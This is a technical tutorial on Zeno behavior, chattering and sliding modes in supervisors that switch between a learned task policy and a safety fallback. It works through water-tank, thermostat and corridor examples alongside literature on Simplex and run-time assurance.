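# Zeno behavior, chattering and hysteresis in switching between a task policy and a safety fallback

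## The supervisor, its two controllers and the switching surface

Many automatically controlled machines have two controllers for one job. A controller is a rule that turns the machine's current state (its position, speed and whatever else the designers track) into a command for the motors or rudders. One controller pursues the goal as well as it can, while the other does little more than keep the machine out of danger. A third component, the supervisor, decides from moment to moment which of them acts. A supervisor that switches very often causes trouble. *Zeno behavior* means infinitely many switches within a finite time, which can happen only in an idealized model. *Chattering* is rapid but finite switching back and forth. *Hysteresis* is a remedy that puts a gap between the condition for handing control over and the condition for handing it back.

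The *task policy* is the controller that pursues the goal. It is often a neural network or another learned program, and it has no safety guarantee. The *fallback* is the controller that engineers trust to keep the machine in safe states or return it to them. A supervisor with these two controllers is one kind of *safety filter*, or shield, a component that lets the task policy's action through when it classifies the action as safe and otherwise replaces or corrects it.

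The task policy can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) recounts a flight over Arizona in May 2016 on which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up. For computer controllers, a common pattern is the Simplex architecture. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) extends it from single machines to groups of robots. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applies it to path following, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still describes it with the same three parts. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour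 Tree Controllers* (2023) describes a similar arrangement in robotics, where a behavior tree (a branching program of conditions and actions) selects what the robot does. The terms vary between these works.

| Source | Task policy | Fallback | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | primary controller | backup controller | monitor and decision logic |
| Mehmood and colleagues | advanced controller | baseline controller | decision module |
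| *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* | high-performance controller | high-assurance controller | decision module |
| *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* | Data Driven controller | Reduce Risk | "Risk OK" condition |

In the simplest case, the supervisor reads the state x, computes a number h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and compares it with a threshold ε. The task policy acts when h(x) is larger than ε, and the fallback acts when h(x) is between zero and ε. The *switching surface* is the set of states at which the decision changes. If n numbers describe the state, the surface has n − 1 dimensions, so it is a line or a curve when n = 2.

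The surface has to lie some distance inside the limit it protects. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not hit anything yet, but braking can't prevent the crash. Designers therefore first work out the *recoverable* states, from which the fallback can keep the machine safe indefinitely. Mehmood and colleagues then shrink this set by the largest change in state that can occur in one decision period, and their supervisor switches to the fallback as soon as the state is outside the smaller set.

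The supervisor must also decide when to return control to the task policy. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two designs. An *unlatched* supervisor returns control as soon as the condition that called the fallback no longer holds. A *latched* one keeps the fallback in charge until a separate release condition holds, as the F-16 system does when it continues its maneuver until the aircraft is clear of the ground. A latched supervisor needs a memory because, unlike in an unlatched design, the present state alone doesn't determine which controller is in charge. Either one may be in charge at the same position and speed, depending on what happened before. Theorists call the controller in charge the *mode* and treat it as part of the state, alongside the positions and speeds.

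### Hybrid automata

A *hybrid system* has some quantities that change smoothly and others that jump. Its standard model is the *hybrid automaton*, which *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) presents as a graph whose vertices are modes and whose edges are possible switches between them. Each mode has a *flow*, a differential equation for the motion in that mode, and a *domain*, the region in which that motion may continue. Each edge has a *guard*, the set of states at which the switch may happen, and a *reset*, which fixes the continuous quantities immediately after the switch. The reset for a bouncing ball reverses its velocity at the floor, whereas the reset for a change of controller normally leaves position and speed unchanged.

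Johansson, Lygeros and Sastry illustrate the parts with a thermostat in *Modeling of Hybrid Systems*. The temperature x follows ẋ = −x with the radiator off and ẋ = −x + 25 with it on, where ẋ is the rate of change of x. The guard for switching on is x ≤ 18, and the domain of the "off" mode is x ≥ 16. At 17 degrees the radiator may therefore come on or stay off, but at 16 it must come on, because further cooling would take x out of the domain. The guard for switching off is x ≥ 20, and the upper limit is 22 degrees.

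An *execution* is one run of such a model, in which periods of continuous motion in a single mode alternate with switches between modes. The *dwell time* is the time between consecutive switches. In the thermostat, the radiator turns on at 18 degrees or below and cannot turn off until the temperature reaches 20. Under the flow just given, that climb takes at least ln(7/5), or about 0.34, of the model's time units, so every dwell time in the heating mode is at least that long.

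### The corridor example

A vehicle drives along a corridor. Its position is (x, y) in metres, where y is its progress along the corridor, and there is a wall at x = 1. The task policy sets the velocity to (1, 1) m/s, so the vehicle drifts towards the wall as it advances. The fallback sets the velocity to (−2, 0) m/s, so the vehicle moves directly away from the wall and makes no progress. The model has no inertia, so the velocity changes at the instant the mode does.

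The supervisor calls the fallback when x reaches 0.9 and returns control to the task policy as soon as x is below 0.9. This design is unlatched, and its switching surface is the line x = 0.9. The wall is 0.1 m beyond the line, so at the task policy's speed the supervisor has 0.1 s to act.

If the vehicle starts at (0.6, 0), the task policy controls it, x increases at 1 m/s, and the vehicle reaches the line at (0.9, 0.3) after 0.3 s. If a gust has instead pushed the vehicle to x = 0.96, the fallback controls it, x decreases at 2 m/s, and the vehicle returns to the line after 0.03 s with y unchanged. From either side, the active controller drives the vehicle towards the line.

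A sign test leads to the same conclusion and also works for harder systems. It uses a function S that is zero on the surface, here S = x − 0.9, and the rate of change of S under each controller. *Hybrid Planning and Control for Multiple Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Input Constraints* (2018) uses the product of the two rates. If the product is positive, both controllers carry the state across the surface in the same direction, so the state crosses it and moves away. In the corridor the rates are +1 and −2, so their product is −2 and the vehicle fails the test.

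Between 18 and 20 degrees, neither of the thermostat's guards holds, so the active mode continues. The corridor has no such interval because its call and return thresholds are equal. *Robust Simulation for Hybrid Systems* (Aljarbouh and Caillaud, 2015) identifies equal thresholds for the transitions between two modes as the physical origin of chattering, because the system starts to oscillate around them.

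### Zeno executions, sliding and chattering

Zeno behavior, sliding and chattering at a surface like x = 0.9 are different things, though writers sometimes use the words interchangeably. An execution is Zeno if it switches infinitely many times in a finite time, so only its switching times matter. For example, dwell times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a second and so on make an execution Zeno because they add up to one second. One second is then the *Zeno time*, and the model alone does not define any motion after it.

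In a *sliding mode*, the state moves along the switching surface with a velocity that neither controller commands. The standard definition of this velocity, introduced by the Russian mathematician A. F. Filippov, is a weighted average of the velocities the two controllers command. Because this averaged motion replaces the alternation between controllers, a sliding solution has no sequence of switches to count.

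Chattering, in the sense of rapid but finite switching, is what happens in real computers and machines. A supervisor that decides at fixed intervals has a maximum switching rate. The supervisor of Mehmood and colleagues decides once every η seconds, so with η = 0.01 s it can switch at most 100 times per second. Chattering can also occur where the idealized model predicts only one switch. If the state crosses the switching surface slowly and the sensor is noisy, the measured value may pass the threshold several times before the crossing is over.

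*Decentralized Goal Assignment and Trajectory Generation in Multi-Robot Networks* (Panagou, Turpin and Kumar, 2014) distinguishes two ways a system can make infinitely many switches in finite time. A system is "genuinely Zeno" if every dwell time is positive but their sum is finite. It is "chattering Zeno" if every dwell time is zero from some switch onwards. The paper attributes chattering to a surface on which the two velocity fields oppose each other, as they do at x = 0.9.

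The literature does not use "chattering" consistently. Caponigro, Ghezzi and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation controls*, use it for controls that switch infinitely often in a finite time, and note that hybrid systems researchers often call this the Zeno phenomenon. Aljarbouh and Caillaud define chattering executions in the same way. The aircraft paper goes directly from "no chattering" on a surface to "no Zeno behavior" there. By contrast, *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) defines chattering as frequent but finite jumps and lists Zeno behavior as a separate danger to the actuators. Usage differs even between two related papers on the same construction, in which each behavior of a robot is a mode. Johansson, Lygeros and Sastry (1999), in *Behavior Based Robotics Using Regularized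 Hybrid Automata*, report infinitely many transitions in finite time, while *Behavior Based Robotics Using Hybrid Automata* (2000) uses the term "chattering executions".

Hobbs and colleagues use "chatter" in yet another sense, for a lack of smoothness, meaning that a small change in the starting state or in the task policy's command produces a jump in the command that reaches the machine. They list its practical effects as worn actuators, interruptions to on-board components and an unpleasant ride for passengers. They associate chatter with Simplex designs and recommend smoother filters to counter it, whereas *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* gives the chattering of safety filters as a reason to choose Simplex. These recommendations conflict unless the word means something different in each, so a reader comparing such claims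 should first check which meaning applies. The unqualified term "chattering" is best kept for the finite case.

### Two sound controllers and the motion between them

A typical proof about a fallback shows that the state never leaves the recoverable set if it starts there and the fallback stays in control. The second condition fails whenever the supervisor hands control back to the task policy. The proof still holds for the fallback alone, but it doesn't cover a system that switches between the two controllers.

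Engineers can fix this by proving that the combined system is safe. Mehmood and colleagues do so one decision at a time. When the task policy is in charge, the supervisor has checked that even the worst action cannot make the next state unrecoverable. When the fallback is in charge, its own action keeps the state recoverable. The argument holds however often the modes alternate, but it assumes that decisions come at fixed intervals, so it does not cover an idealized supervisor that can switch at any instant. The theorem also does not show that the robots make progress.

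Proofs of convergence to a goal include assumptions about the switching itself. Panagou and colleagues assume that their rule for switching between goal assignments switches only finitely many times per unit of time, and prove that the robots reach their goals under this rule. They then add hysteresis to the rule to make the assumption true.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* warns that oscillation between controllers may lead to instability even though each of them is stable, and a small example confirms that this is possible. In the example, the state is a pair of numbers (p, q) that changes once per time step. Controller A turns (p, q) into (2q, 0), and controller B turns it into (0, 2p). Either controller alone brings every state to (0, 0) in two steps. If they alternate from (0, 1), starting with A, the state becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and continues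 to double in size at every step without limit.

The corridor example has no such explosion, but its proofs have the same gap. Under the fallback, x only decreases, so a vehicle starting at x = 0.9 can't touch the wall. Under the task policy, the vehicle advances at 1 m/s. Both statements are correct, but neither gives the vehicle's velocity on the line x = 0.9, where the supervisor switches away from each controller almost as soon as it takes over.

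## Zeno executions: infinitely many switches in finite time

In the corridor example, the vehicle reaches the line x = 0.9 after 0.3 s. Suppose the guards are x ≥ 0.9 for calling the fallback and x ≤ 0.9 for returning control to the task policy. Both guards hold on the line, so the model can switch back and forth between the fallback and the task policy infinitely many times, all at 0.3 s.

An execution is Zeno if it has infinitely many switches and its dwell times have a finite sum. This definition covers both kinds that Panagou and colleagues distinguish: executions whose dwell times are zero from some switch onwards, as here, and executions whose dwell times stay positive but shrink towards zero.

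In *Zeno Hybrid Automata*, Johansson also applies the word "Zeno" to whole models, calling a hybrid automaton Zeno if it has a starting state from which every infinite execution is Zeno. He mentions a looser definition that requires only one Zeno execution. The two definitions agree for deterministic models but can differ for models that allow several executions from the same state.

Authors differ on whether infinitely many simultaneous switches should count as Zeno behavior. Goebel and Teel, in *Lyapunov characterization of Zeno behavior in hybrid systems*, exclude executions that reach the Zeno time after finitely many switches and then switch infinitely many times at that instant, so the corridor execution is not Zeno in their sense. Lamperski and Ames, in *On the Existence of Zeno Behavior in Hybrid Systems*, require only one nonzero dwell time, and the corridor execution has one because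 the vehicle drives for 0.3 s before the first switch. Most of the theory below concerns shrinking intervals between switches, and the standard example is a pair of water tanks.

### One hose and two leaking tanks

Johansson, Lygeros and colleagues take the example in *Hybrid Automata* (2000) from the computer scientists Alur and Henzinger. Two tanks leak at constant rates, and one hose can fill only one of them at a time. A supervisor must keep each tank's volume at or above a minimum. It moves the hose to a tank as soon as the volume there falls to the minimum, and the move takes no time.

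Suppose each tank loses 1 unit of water per unit of time, the hose delivers 1.5, and both minimum levels are 0. The tank under the hose then gains 0.5 per unit of time while the other loses 1. The run starts when the hose moves to tank 1, which is empty, while tank 2 holds 1 unit.

| Time | Hose moves to | Volume in tank 1 | Volume in tank 2 | Time to next switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | tank 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
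| 1 | tank 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3/2 | tank 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 7/4 | tank 2 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |

Tank 2 needs one unit of time to empty, during which tank 1 gains half a unit of water. That half unit lasts half as long, and the pattern repeats at half the scale. The dwell times 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, which is the Zeno time.

The same calculation with letters shows when this happens. Let v₁ and v₂ be the outflows and w the inflow, and let tank 2 be an amount a above its minimum when the hose moves to tank 1. Tank 2 reaches its minimum after a/v₂, and by then tank 1 has gained a(w − v₁)/v₂. The hose moves to tank 2 and stays until tank 1 has lost that gain. At the end of this round trip, tank 2 is above its minimum by a times the factor

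(w − v₁)(w − v₂) / (v₁v₂).

The dwell times form a convergent series if the factor is below 1. Multiplying out gives w² < w(v₁ + v₂), or w < v₁ + v₂. The calculation also assumes that a tank's water level rises while the hose is over it, so w must exceed each outflow. The supervisor is therefore Zeno when the inflow is larger than each outflow but smaller than their sum. If w is below one of the outflows, the level in that tank falls below its minimum even with the hose over it, and the supervisor fails without any rapid switching. If w equals the sum, the dwell times repeat forever, and if w is larger, they grow.

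A shorter derivation of the Zeno time uses the total volume, which falls at the rate v₁ + v₂ − w wherever the hose is. Both tanks are at their minima at the Zeno time, so that time is the initial total volume above the minima divided by this rate. In the example this is 1/0.5 = 2.

The dwell times need not shrink at every switch. Johansson's lecture uses outflows of 2 and 3, an inflow of 4 and minimum levels of 1, starting with 2 units in each tank and the hose over tank 1. The dwell times are then 1/3, 5/6, 5/18, 5/18, 5/54, 5/54 and so on. The second is longer than the first, and later ones come in equal pairs, but the total is again 2. A monitor that checked for steadily shrinking intervals would miss this pattern.

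As the Zeno time approaches, the volumes converge to a limit but the hose's position does not. Johansson proves that in models where a switch leaves the continuous state unchanged, the continuous state of a Zeno execution converges to a single point. The state's speed is bounded, so it can't move far in the little time that remains. The mode keeps alternating up to the Zeno time, so the model does not determine which controller is in charge at that moment.

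A bouncing ball is the other textbook case. A ball that leaves the floor at speed s stays in the air for 2s/g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, and after the next bounce it leaves at speed cs, with c between 0 and 1. With c = 1/2, g = 10 and an initial speed of 10, the flights last 2, 1, 1/2 and so on, which add up to a Zeno time of 4. This model has only one mode, and the infinite series comes from resetting the velocity at each bounce. Johansson and colleagues contrast this with the tanks, where moving the hose changes no volume. After the Zeno time, the ball can lie on the floor, but there is no obvious way to continue the tank model.

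### Tests for Zeno behavior

A model has finitely many modes, so an execution with infinitely many switches must revisit some of them. Johansson concludes that a Zeno automaton must have a cycle in its graph of modes. Any supervisor that can return control to the task policy has such a cycle, so this test can rule out Zeno behavior only for supervisors that never return control.

Johansson gives a stricter condition for a class that includes models in which switches happen only at the edge of a domain and leave the continuous state unchanged. If a Zeno execution of such a model keeps alternating between two modes, its limit point must lie on the edges of both domains. The tanks meet this condition because the hose must leave each tank when the other reaches its minimum, and both levels can be at their minimum at the same point. In the corridor, both domains end on the line x = 0.9. A hysteresis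 band separates the two edges, so they have no common point.

These conditions are necessary, but they don't prove that a model is Zeno. Heymann, Lin and colleagues, in *Analysis of Zeno Behaviors in Hybrid Systems*, give an exact test for systems whose variables change at constant rates in each mode and must all stay at or above zero. They call a system *strongly Zeno* if all its runs are Zeno, and *weakly Zeno* if only some are. Their idea is to ignore the order of the switches and record only the fraction of time spent in each mode. Let K be the table of rates, with one row for each variable and one column for each mode, and let α be the list of time fractions, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. The state at time t is then

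x(t) = x(0) + t·Kα.

If some α makes every entry of Kα nonnegative, a controller can continue forever by switching in those proportions, which keeps the state close to a straight line that never leaves the permitted region. If no such α exists, at least one variable must eventually become negative however the controller switches, so no permitted run can last forever. Under some further assumptions about the modes, the system is strongly Zeno exactly when no such α exists.

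For the tanks with outflows of 1 and an inflow of 1.5, let a be the fraction of time the hose spends over tank 1. The average rates of change are 1.5a − 1 for tank 1 and 1.5(1 − a) − 1 for tank 2. The first is nonnegative only if a ≥ 2/3, and the second only if a ≤ 1/3. No value of a satisfies both conditions, so the tanks are strongly Zeno.

Weakly Zeno systems can be hard to recognize. Heymann and colleagues describe a system with three variables and three modes that is Zeno when it starts at (2, 90, 130) but not when it starts at (1, 90, 131). In a separate pair of systems, the rates are identical and only the destinations of the switches differ, yet one system is Zeno and a simulated run of the other is not. If there are as many variables as modes and the matrix K is invertible, as it is for these tanks, either all runs are Zeno or none are, so the difference between strong and weak disappears.

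The test can also be used when there is some uncertainty about the rates. If even the most favorable rates admit no suitable α, the system is strongly Zeno. If the least favorable rates admit one, and the system has as many variables as modes and an invertible K, it isn't Zeno. The two-tank system is therefore strongly Zeno if the inflow is known to lie between 1.5 and 1.8, and not Zeno if it lies between 2.1 and 2.3. If the inflow is only known to lie between 1.5 and 2.5, the test is inconclusive.

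#### Lyapunov functions

When the rates vary with the state, the usual tool is a Lyapunov function, a nonnegative number V computed from the state that only decreases as the system runs. Engineers normally use one to prove that a system settles at a point, but Goebel and Teel also use it to bound how long this takes. They require V to fall at a rate of at least 1 during continuous motion and to fall at every switch. Since V cannot become negative, the time remaining is at most the current value of V, however many switches occur. They prove that such a V exists exactly when solutions converge to the limit set within a time that shrinks to zero as the starting point approaches that set. With two further conditions, which ensure that solutions spend a positive time in continuous motion and never actually reach the set, this characterizes a uniform kind of Zeno behavior near it.

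A function of this kind for the two tanks is V = 4 × (volume in the tank under the hose) + 3 × (volume in the other tank). Between switches, V changes at the rate 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 1 = −1. At a switch, one tank is empty and the weight on the other drops from 4 to 3, so V falls by a quarter. At the start V = 3, which is an upper bound on the Zeno time of 2.

Lamperski and Ames give a sufficient condition closer to the hand calculation. They map each mode to two numbers, one that falls to zero and triggers the switch and one that grows from zero in the meantime. After the switch, the number that grew starts to fall. For each mode they compute how much the growing number gains per unit the other loses, including any change made by the reset. If the product of these ratios around the cycle is below 1, every execution that starts near the limit point is Zeno. For the tanks, each ratio is 1/2 and the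 product is 1/4, the same factor as before. The method also handles mechanical examples such as a ball bouncing on a wavy surface, where the limit points form a continuum.

Finding a suitable V by hand is difficult for larger systems, so Murti and Peet (2013), in *A Sum-of-Squares Approach to the Analysis of Zeno Stability*, automate the search. Testing whether a polynomial is ever negative is intractable in general, but a polynomial that equals a sum of squares cannot be negative, and a standard kind of convex optimization can find such a sum efficiently. Their program searches for one polynomial V per mode and expresses each Lyapunov condition as a sum of squares. For a system with three modes and nonlinear motion, it found polynomials of degree 8 that prove Zeno behavior near the origin. A failed search does not rule out Zeno behavior, since polynomials of a higher degree might still work.

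These tests are better at establishing Zeno behavior than at ruling it out in practice. Goebel and Teel construct a system that has no Zeno solutions but acquires some under arbitrarily small perturbations. A proof that a supervisor's nominal model is free of Zeno behavior may therefore not hold for a very slightly different model.

### Requirements that switching cannot meet

According to Heymann and colleagues, Zeno behavior can occur when a controller switches faster and faster in a failed attempt to keep the state inside a permitted region. Staying inside the region is an *invariance requirement*, a condition that must hold at all times, and safety requirements usually have this form. In the tank example, each move of the hose refills the tank that is about to run low. No sequence of moves can make up for a total inflow of 1.5 against a total outflow of 2, so each move delays the shortage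 by less time than the one before.

Standard methods for designing supervisors can miss Zeno behavior. They start with the forbidden states and repeatedly add the states from which every policy leads into the forbidden region within one switch, then two, and so on. They stop when a round adds no new states, and the resulting supervisor switches only when the state reaches the boundary of the remaining states. For the class of systems that Heymann and colleagues study, the method finishes after one round and yields exactly the rule for the hose, whether or not there is enough water. The method's guarantee holds only if the system is not Zeno.

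Late switching can also cause Zeno behavior, even when the requirement can be met. Heymann and colleagues give an example with four modes and two variables that is Zeno when the supervisor waits until a variable reaches zero. If the supervisor switches earlier and spends 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4 of the time in the four modes, the system stays in the permitted region forever. This matters for safety filters because designers often want them to intervene as late and as little as possible. The example has no least intrusive safe supervisor, because any supervisor that lets the state approach the limit point and then changes to the safe proportions could have waited a little longer and intervened less. It refuted an earlier conjecture that a least intrusive safe supervisor exists whenever a safe one does.

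In the corridor, the fallback alone meets the safety requirement, so the infinitely many switches come only from the equal thresholds. Zeno behavior in a model is therefore a reason to check whether the safety requirement can be met, but it doesn't prove that the requirement can't be met.

Caponigro and colleagues describe *Fuller's problem*, whose optimal solution has infinitely many switches. The goal is to bring an object to rest at the origin in a fixed time, with acceleration between −1 and 1, while minimizing the integral of its squared distance from the origin. The optimal control alternates between full acceleration in one direction and the other, and the switches accumulate at the final time, when the object comes to rest at the origin as required.

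### Proofs and simulations at the Zeno time

Many safety proofs for switched systems use induction over the switches. They show that the starting state is safe, and that if the system is safe immediately after one switch, it stays safe up to and including the next. It follows that the system is safe after any finite number of switches.

This proof works for the tank supervisor. Both volumes start at or above the minimum, and the hose always moves before either tank falls below it. Only finitely many switches precede any moment before time 2, so the proof covers all those moments. The proof is correct, but it does not cover time 2 or later, because the execution has no switches then and the induction never reaches those times. If the tanks still hold water below their minima, the leaks continue, and at time 3 the two tanks together are half a unit short of the requirement.

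The proof by Mehmood and colleagues avoids this gap because their decision period η is fixed, so n decisions always take time nη and the induction eventually covers any moment. An induction over switches is incomplete without a lower limit on the dwell time or some other proof that the switches do not accumulate.

*Enclosing the Behavior of a Hybrid System*, by Konečný, Taha and colleagues, surveyed the verification tools of its time and found that most did not handle Zeno systems. KeYMaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, relied on the assumption that the model had no Zeno behavior, and the reachability tool Flow* required the user to set an upper limit on the number of switches.

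Johansson, Lygeros and colleagues (1999) warned in *Simulation of Zeno hybrid automata* that Zeno models can make simulation considerably slower and less accurate. Konečný and colleagues tested five tools on a ball that is dropped from a height of 10, with g = 10, and loses half its speed at each bounce. Its Zeno time is about 4.24. When the model tested whether the height was exactly zero, most tools missed the bounce and the ball fell through the floor. With the test "zero or less", it still fell through in OpenModelica. Yampa and Charon produced results beyond the Zeno time, but only because they did not try to detect every bounce. SystemModeler, and Simulink with one formulation of the model, became slower and slower as they approached the Zeno time and got stuck. Simulink could also stop handling bounces after a preset number, but this gives no guarantee about the motion that follows.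 The software versions date from the early 2010s, so these results illustrate typical failures and may not describe current products.

Konečný and colleagues propose a method that works without counting switches. It computes a box that contains every state the system could occupy during a short period, then works out where a switch could take those states. If the result lies inside the original box, the box is valid whether the switch happens never, once or infinitely often. The method can therefore compute a guaranteed enclosure past the Zeno time for both the ball and the tanks. To keep the boxes narrow, the modeler has to add logically redundant constraints.

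### Continuing past the Zeno time

An enclosure bounds the possible states after the Zeno time but does not select one motion among them. In *On the regularization of Zeno hybrid automata*, Johansson, Egerstedt and colleagues (1999) extend the execution past the Zeno time by *regularization*. They change the model by a small amount ε so that it is no longer Zeno, then examine what its executions do as ε shrinks to zero. Temporal regularization makes each switch take effect a delay ε after its guard becomes true. Spatial regularization adds hysteresis, so the state has to move by ε before the next switch.

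Before the Zeno time, both versions of the tanks approach the original execution as ε shrinks. After it, they can differ from each other. In the example from Johansson's lecture, the tanks have outflows of 2 and 3 and an inflow of 4, and each holds its minimum of 1 unit at the Zeno time of 2. From then on, the inflow is too little to keep both tanks at their minimum, and the switching rule determines how they share it.

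With a delay, the guards for both moves of the hose already hold, so the hose moves every ε units of time. It spends half its time over each tank, which receives 2 units of water per unit of time on average. Tank 1 loses 2 and stays level, while tank 2 loses 3 and drains. For the spatial version, suppose the hose returns to a tank only after that tank has fallen by ε since the hose left it. The hose then stays over tank 1 for ε/3, while tank 2 falls by ε, and over tank 2 for ε/2, while tank 1 falls by ε. It therefore spends 2/5 of its time over tank 1 and 3/5 over tank 2, and both tanks drain.

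| After the Zeno time | Small delay | Small hysteresis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with the hose over tank 1 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Average rate of change in tank 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Average rate of change in tank 2 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Volumes at time 3 | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

None of these figures contains ε, so making ε smaller doesn't bring the two continuations together. A delay gives the two modes equal times, whereas the hysteresis gives them times that depend on how fast the state moves. The shares coincide when the outflows are equal. The original model gives no basis for choosing between the continuations, because it treats the switch as instantaneous. Johansson and colleagues write in *Hybrid Automata* that in a real installation one or both tanks will drain, depending on the dynamics of the switch. An engineer who needs to know what happens after the Zeno time has to model the actual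 delay, sensor or valve.

Filippov's averaged motion is another possible continuation. For a mobile robot whose supervisor selects among behaviors, Johansson and colleagues add modes to the automaton, and the result performs much like a controller that fuses the behaviors. For optimal control problems, Caponigro and colleagues add a small penalty for each switch to the objective being minimized. The resulting controls switch only finitely often, and their objective value approaches the original optimum as the penalty goes to zero. The ambiguity in the tank example causes no difficulty here because the original problem already defines the best solution.

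Heymann and colleagues object to forced delays as a remedy for the safety problem. If the safety requirement is impossible to meet, a delay removes the Zeno behavior, but the requirement still can't be met, and a designer whose method finds no supervisor may wrongly hope that a shorter delay would help. If a safe supervisor does exist, the chosen delay may be too long for it, and the designer may wrongly conclude that none exists. A delay can steer the design towards a pattern that works only when some switching patterns are Zeno and others are not. Even then, the design method may never finish, as in their four-mode example.

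## Motion along the switching surface: Filippov solutions and sliding modes

When the vehicle in the corridor reaches the line x = 0.9 at 0.3 s, the hybrid automaton switches back and forth endlessly without time advancing. To describe the motion after that, theorists treat the two controllers as a single discontinuous velocity field, equal to (1, 1) where x < 0.9 and (−2, 0) where x ≥ 0.9.

An ordinary solution of such a field is a path whose velocity varies continuously and matches the field at every instant. No such path continues from the line. The field on the line makes x fall at 2 m/s, so x would immediately drop below 0.9, where the field makes it rise at 1 m/s, and a continuously varying velocity can't jump from −2 to +1 m/s.

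Cortés (2009), in *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems*, analyzes a one-variable version of this problem and then tries a weaker definition of a solution, named after Carathéodory. It allows the path's velocity to differ from the field on any set of times whose total length is zero, such as isolated instants. The corridor still has no solution. A path along the line would differ from the field the whole time, because the field's x-component is never zero. A path that left the line would have to move against the field, which points back towards the line on both sides.

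Cortés also gives two fields that differ at only one point, where one has an ordinary solution and the other has none. Similarly, if the supervisor in the corridor commanded (0, 5) at exactly x = 0.9, the vehicle would have a solution that runs along the line at 5 m/s. No sensor can establish that x is exactly 0.9, so a useful definition should ignore the field's value on the line.

### Filippov's average

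Filippov's definition uses the velocities around a state instead of the velocity at it. Take all the velocities that occur within a small ball around the state, leaving out any set of zero volume, and form every weighted average of them. Then shrink the ball to a point. Away from the switching surface, only the active controller's velocity remains. On a surface between two modes, the result is the set of all averages

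(1 − w)·f_T + w·f_F, with w between 0 and 1,

where f_T is the velocity under the task policy and f_F the velocity under the fallback. A Filippov solution is a continuous path (strictly, an absolutely continuous one) whose velocity belongs to this set at almost every instant. *Refracting Filippov systems* (2026) uses the same definition for two modes.

The requirement that the state stay on the surface determines the weight. Take the function S from the sign test, with its sign chosen so that S is negative where the task policy acts. Let a be its rate of change under the task policy and b its rate under the fallback. Up to a common scale factor, a and b are the velocity components normal (perpendicular) to the surface. They cancel if (1 − w)a + wb = 0, which gives

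w = a / (a − b).

In the corridor, a = 1 and b = −2, so the fallback has weight 1/3 and the task policy 2/3. The velocity on the line is

2/3·(1, 1) + 1/3·(−2, 0) = (0, 2/3).

So x stays at 0.9 while y increases at 2/3 m/s. The vehicle reaches the line at (0.9, 0.3) and nine seconds later is at (0.9, 6.3).

The weights can be read as shares of time. The fallback moves the vehicle away from the wall twice as fast as the task policy moves it closer, so the fallback needs half as much time to undo the task policy's drift. In the water tanks, a small delay and a small hysteresis led to different time shares after the Zeno time. The corridor doesn't have this ambiguity, because only one ratio of times keeps the vehicle on the line.

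Cortés uses a brick on a ramp to show that such averages can have physical meaning. In the standard friction model, the friction force has a fixed size and opposes the motion, so it reverses when the velocity changes sign. If friction is strong enough, a brick sliding down the ramp stops and stays where it is. No ordinary solution of the model does this, but the Filippov solution does, since its average corresponds to a friction force that exactly balances gravity. For a supervisor, the average is an approximation, since only one controller is active at any moment. *Data-driven stabilization of switched and constrained linear systems* (2022) notes that sampling, hysteresis and delays prevent ideal sliding in practice, but that ideal sliding still closely approximates the motion of a real system that switches fast.

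### A third controller

Neither controller commands the velocity (0, 2/3), so on the line the vehicle behaves as if it had a third controller that nobody designed or tested. Its motion there depends on both actual controllers and on the direction of the surface, so changing any of them also changes the motion. In the next table, the task policy stays at (1, 1) and the fallback varies.

| Fallback velocity | Weight of fallback | Forward speed on the line |
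|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (−2, 0) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (−9, 0) | 1/10 | 9/10 |
| (−2, −2) | 1/3 | 0 |
| (−2, −5) | 1/3 | −1 |

A gentler fallback slows the vehicle down, because it has to be active for a larger share of the time to keep the vehicle on the line. If the fallback also reverses while it steers away from the wall, the vehicle may stop or drive backwards. Separate tests of the two controllers would not reveal this, because in the last two rows the fallback still moves the vehicle away from the wall and the task policy still advances at 1 m/s.

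In *sliding mode control*, as Cortés describes it, engineers create sliding on purpose. They first choose a surface on which the motion would be stable, then choose controllers that drive the state to it from both sides. The designer of a safety supervisor usually derives the surface from an estimate of which states are safe, so the motion along it is a by-product.

### Crossing, sliding and escaping

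The signs of a and b determine what happens at each point of the switching surface. *On the Relaxation of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (Westenbroek, Sastry and Gonzalez, 2016) uses these signs to divide the surface into three regions.

| a (task policy) | b (fallback) | Region | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | crossing | the state passes to the fallback's side |
| negative | negative | crossing | the state passes to the task policy's side |
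| positive | negative | sliding | both controllers push the state onto the surface |
| negative | positive | escaping | both controllers push the state off the surface |

The aircraft paper used the product of the two rates as a test, but this product is negative for both sliding and escaping. The test therefore shows that the controllers oppose each other, but not whether they hold the state on the surface.

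An escaping surface can arise when the fallback heads for a safe place on its own side of the surface. Suppose a car's fallback pulls over onto the hard shoulder, and the supervisor switches to it whenever the car is to the right of some line. If the task policy steers back to the middle of the lane, a car exactly on the line may go either way, and in practice the smallest disturbance would determine which. Cortés gives the simplest such field, with velocity −1 for negative x and +1 for positive x, and lists three solutions from x = 0, which move left, move right and stay at zero. There are infinitely many, because the state may also stay at zero for any length of time and then leave in either direction. Westenbroek and colleagues write that Filippov's solution concept "breaks down" in the escaping region.

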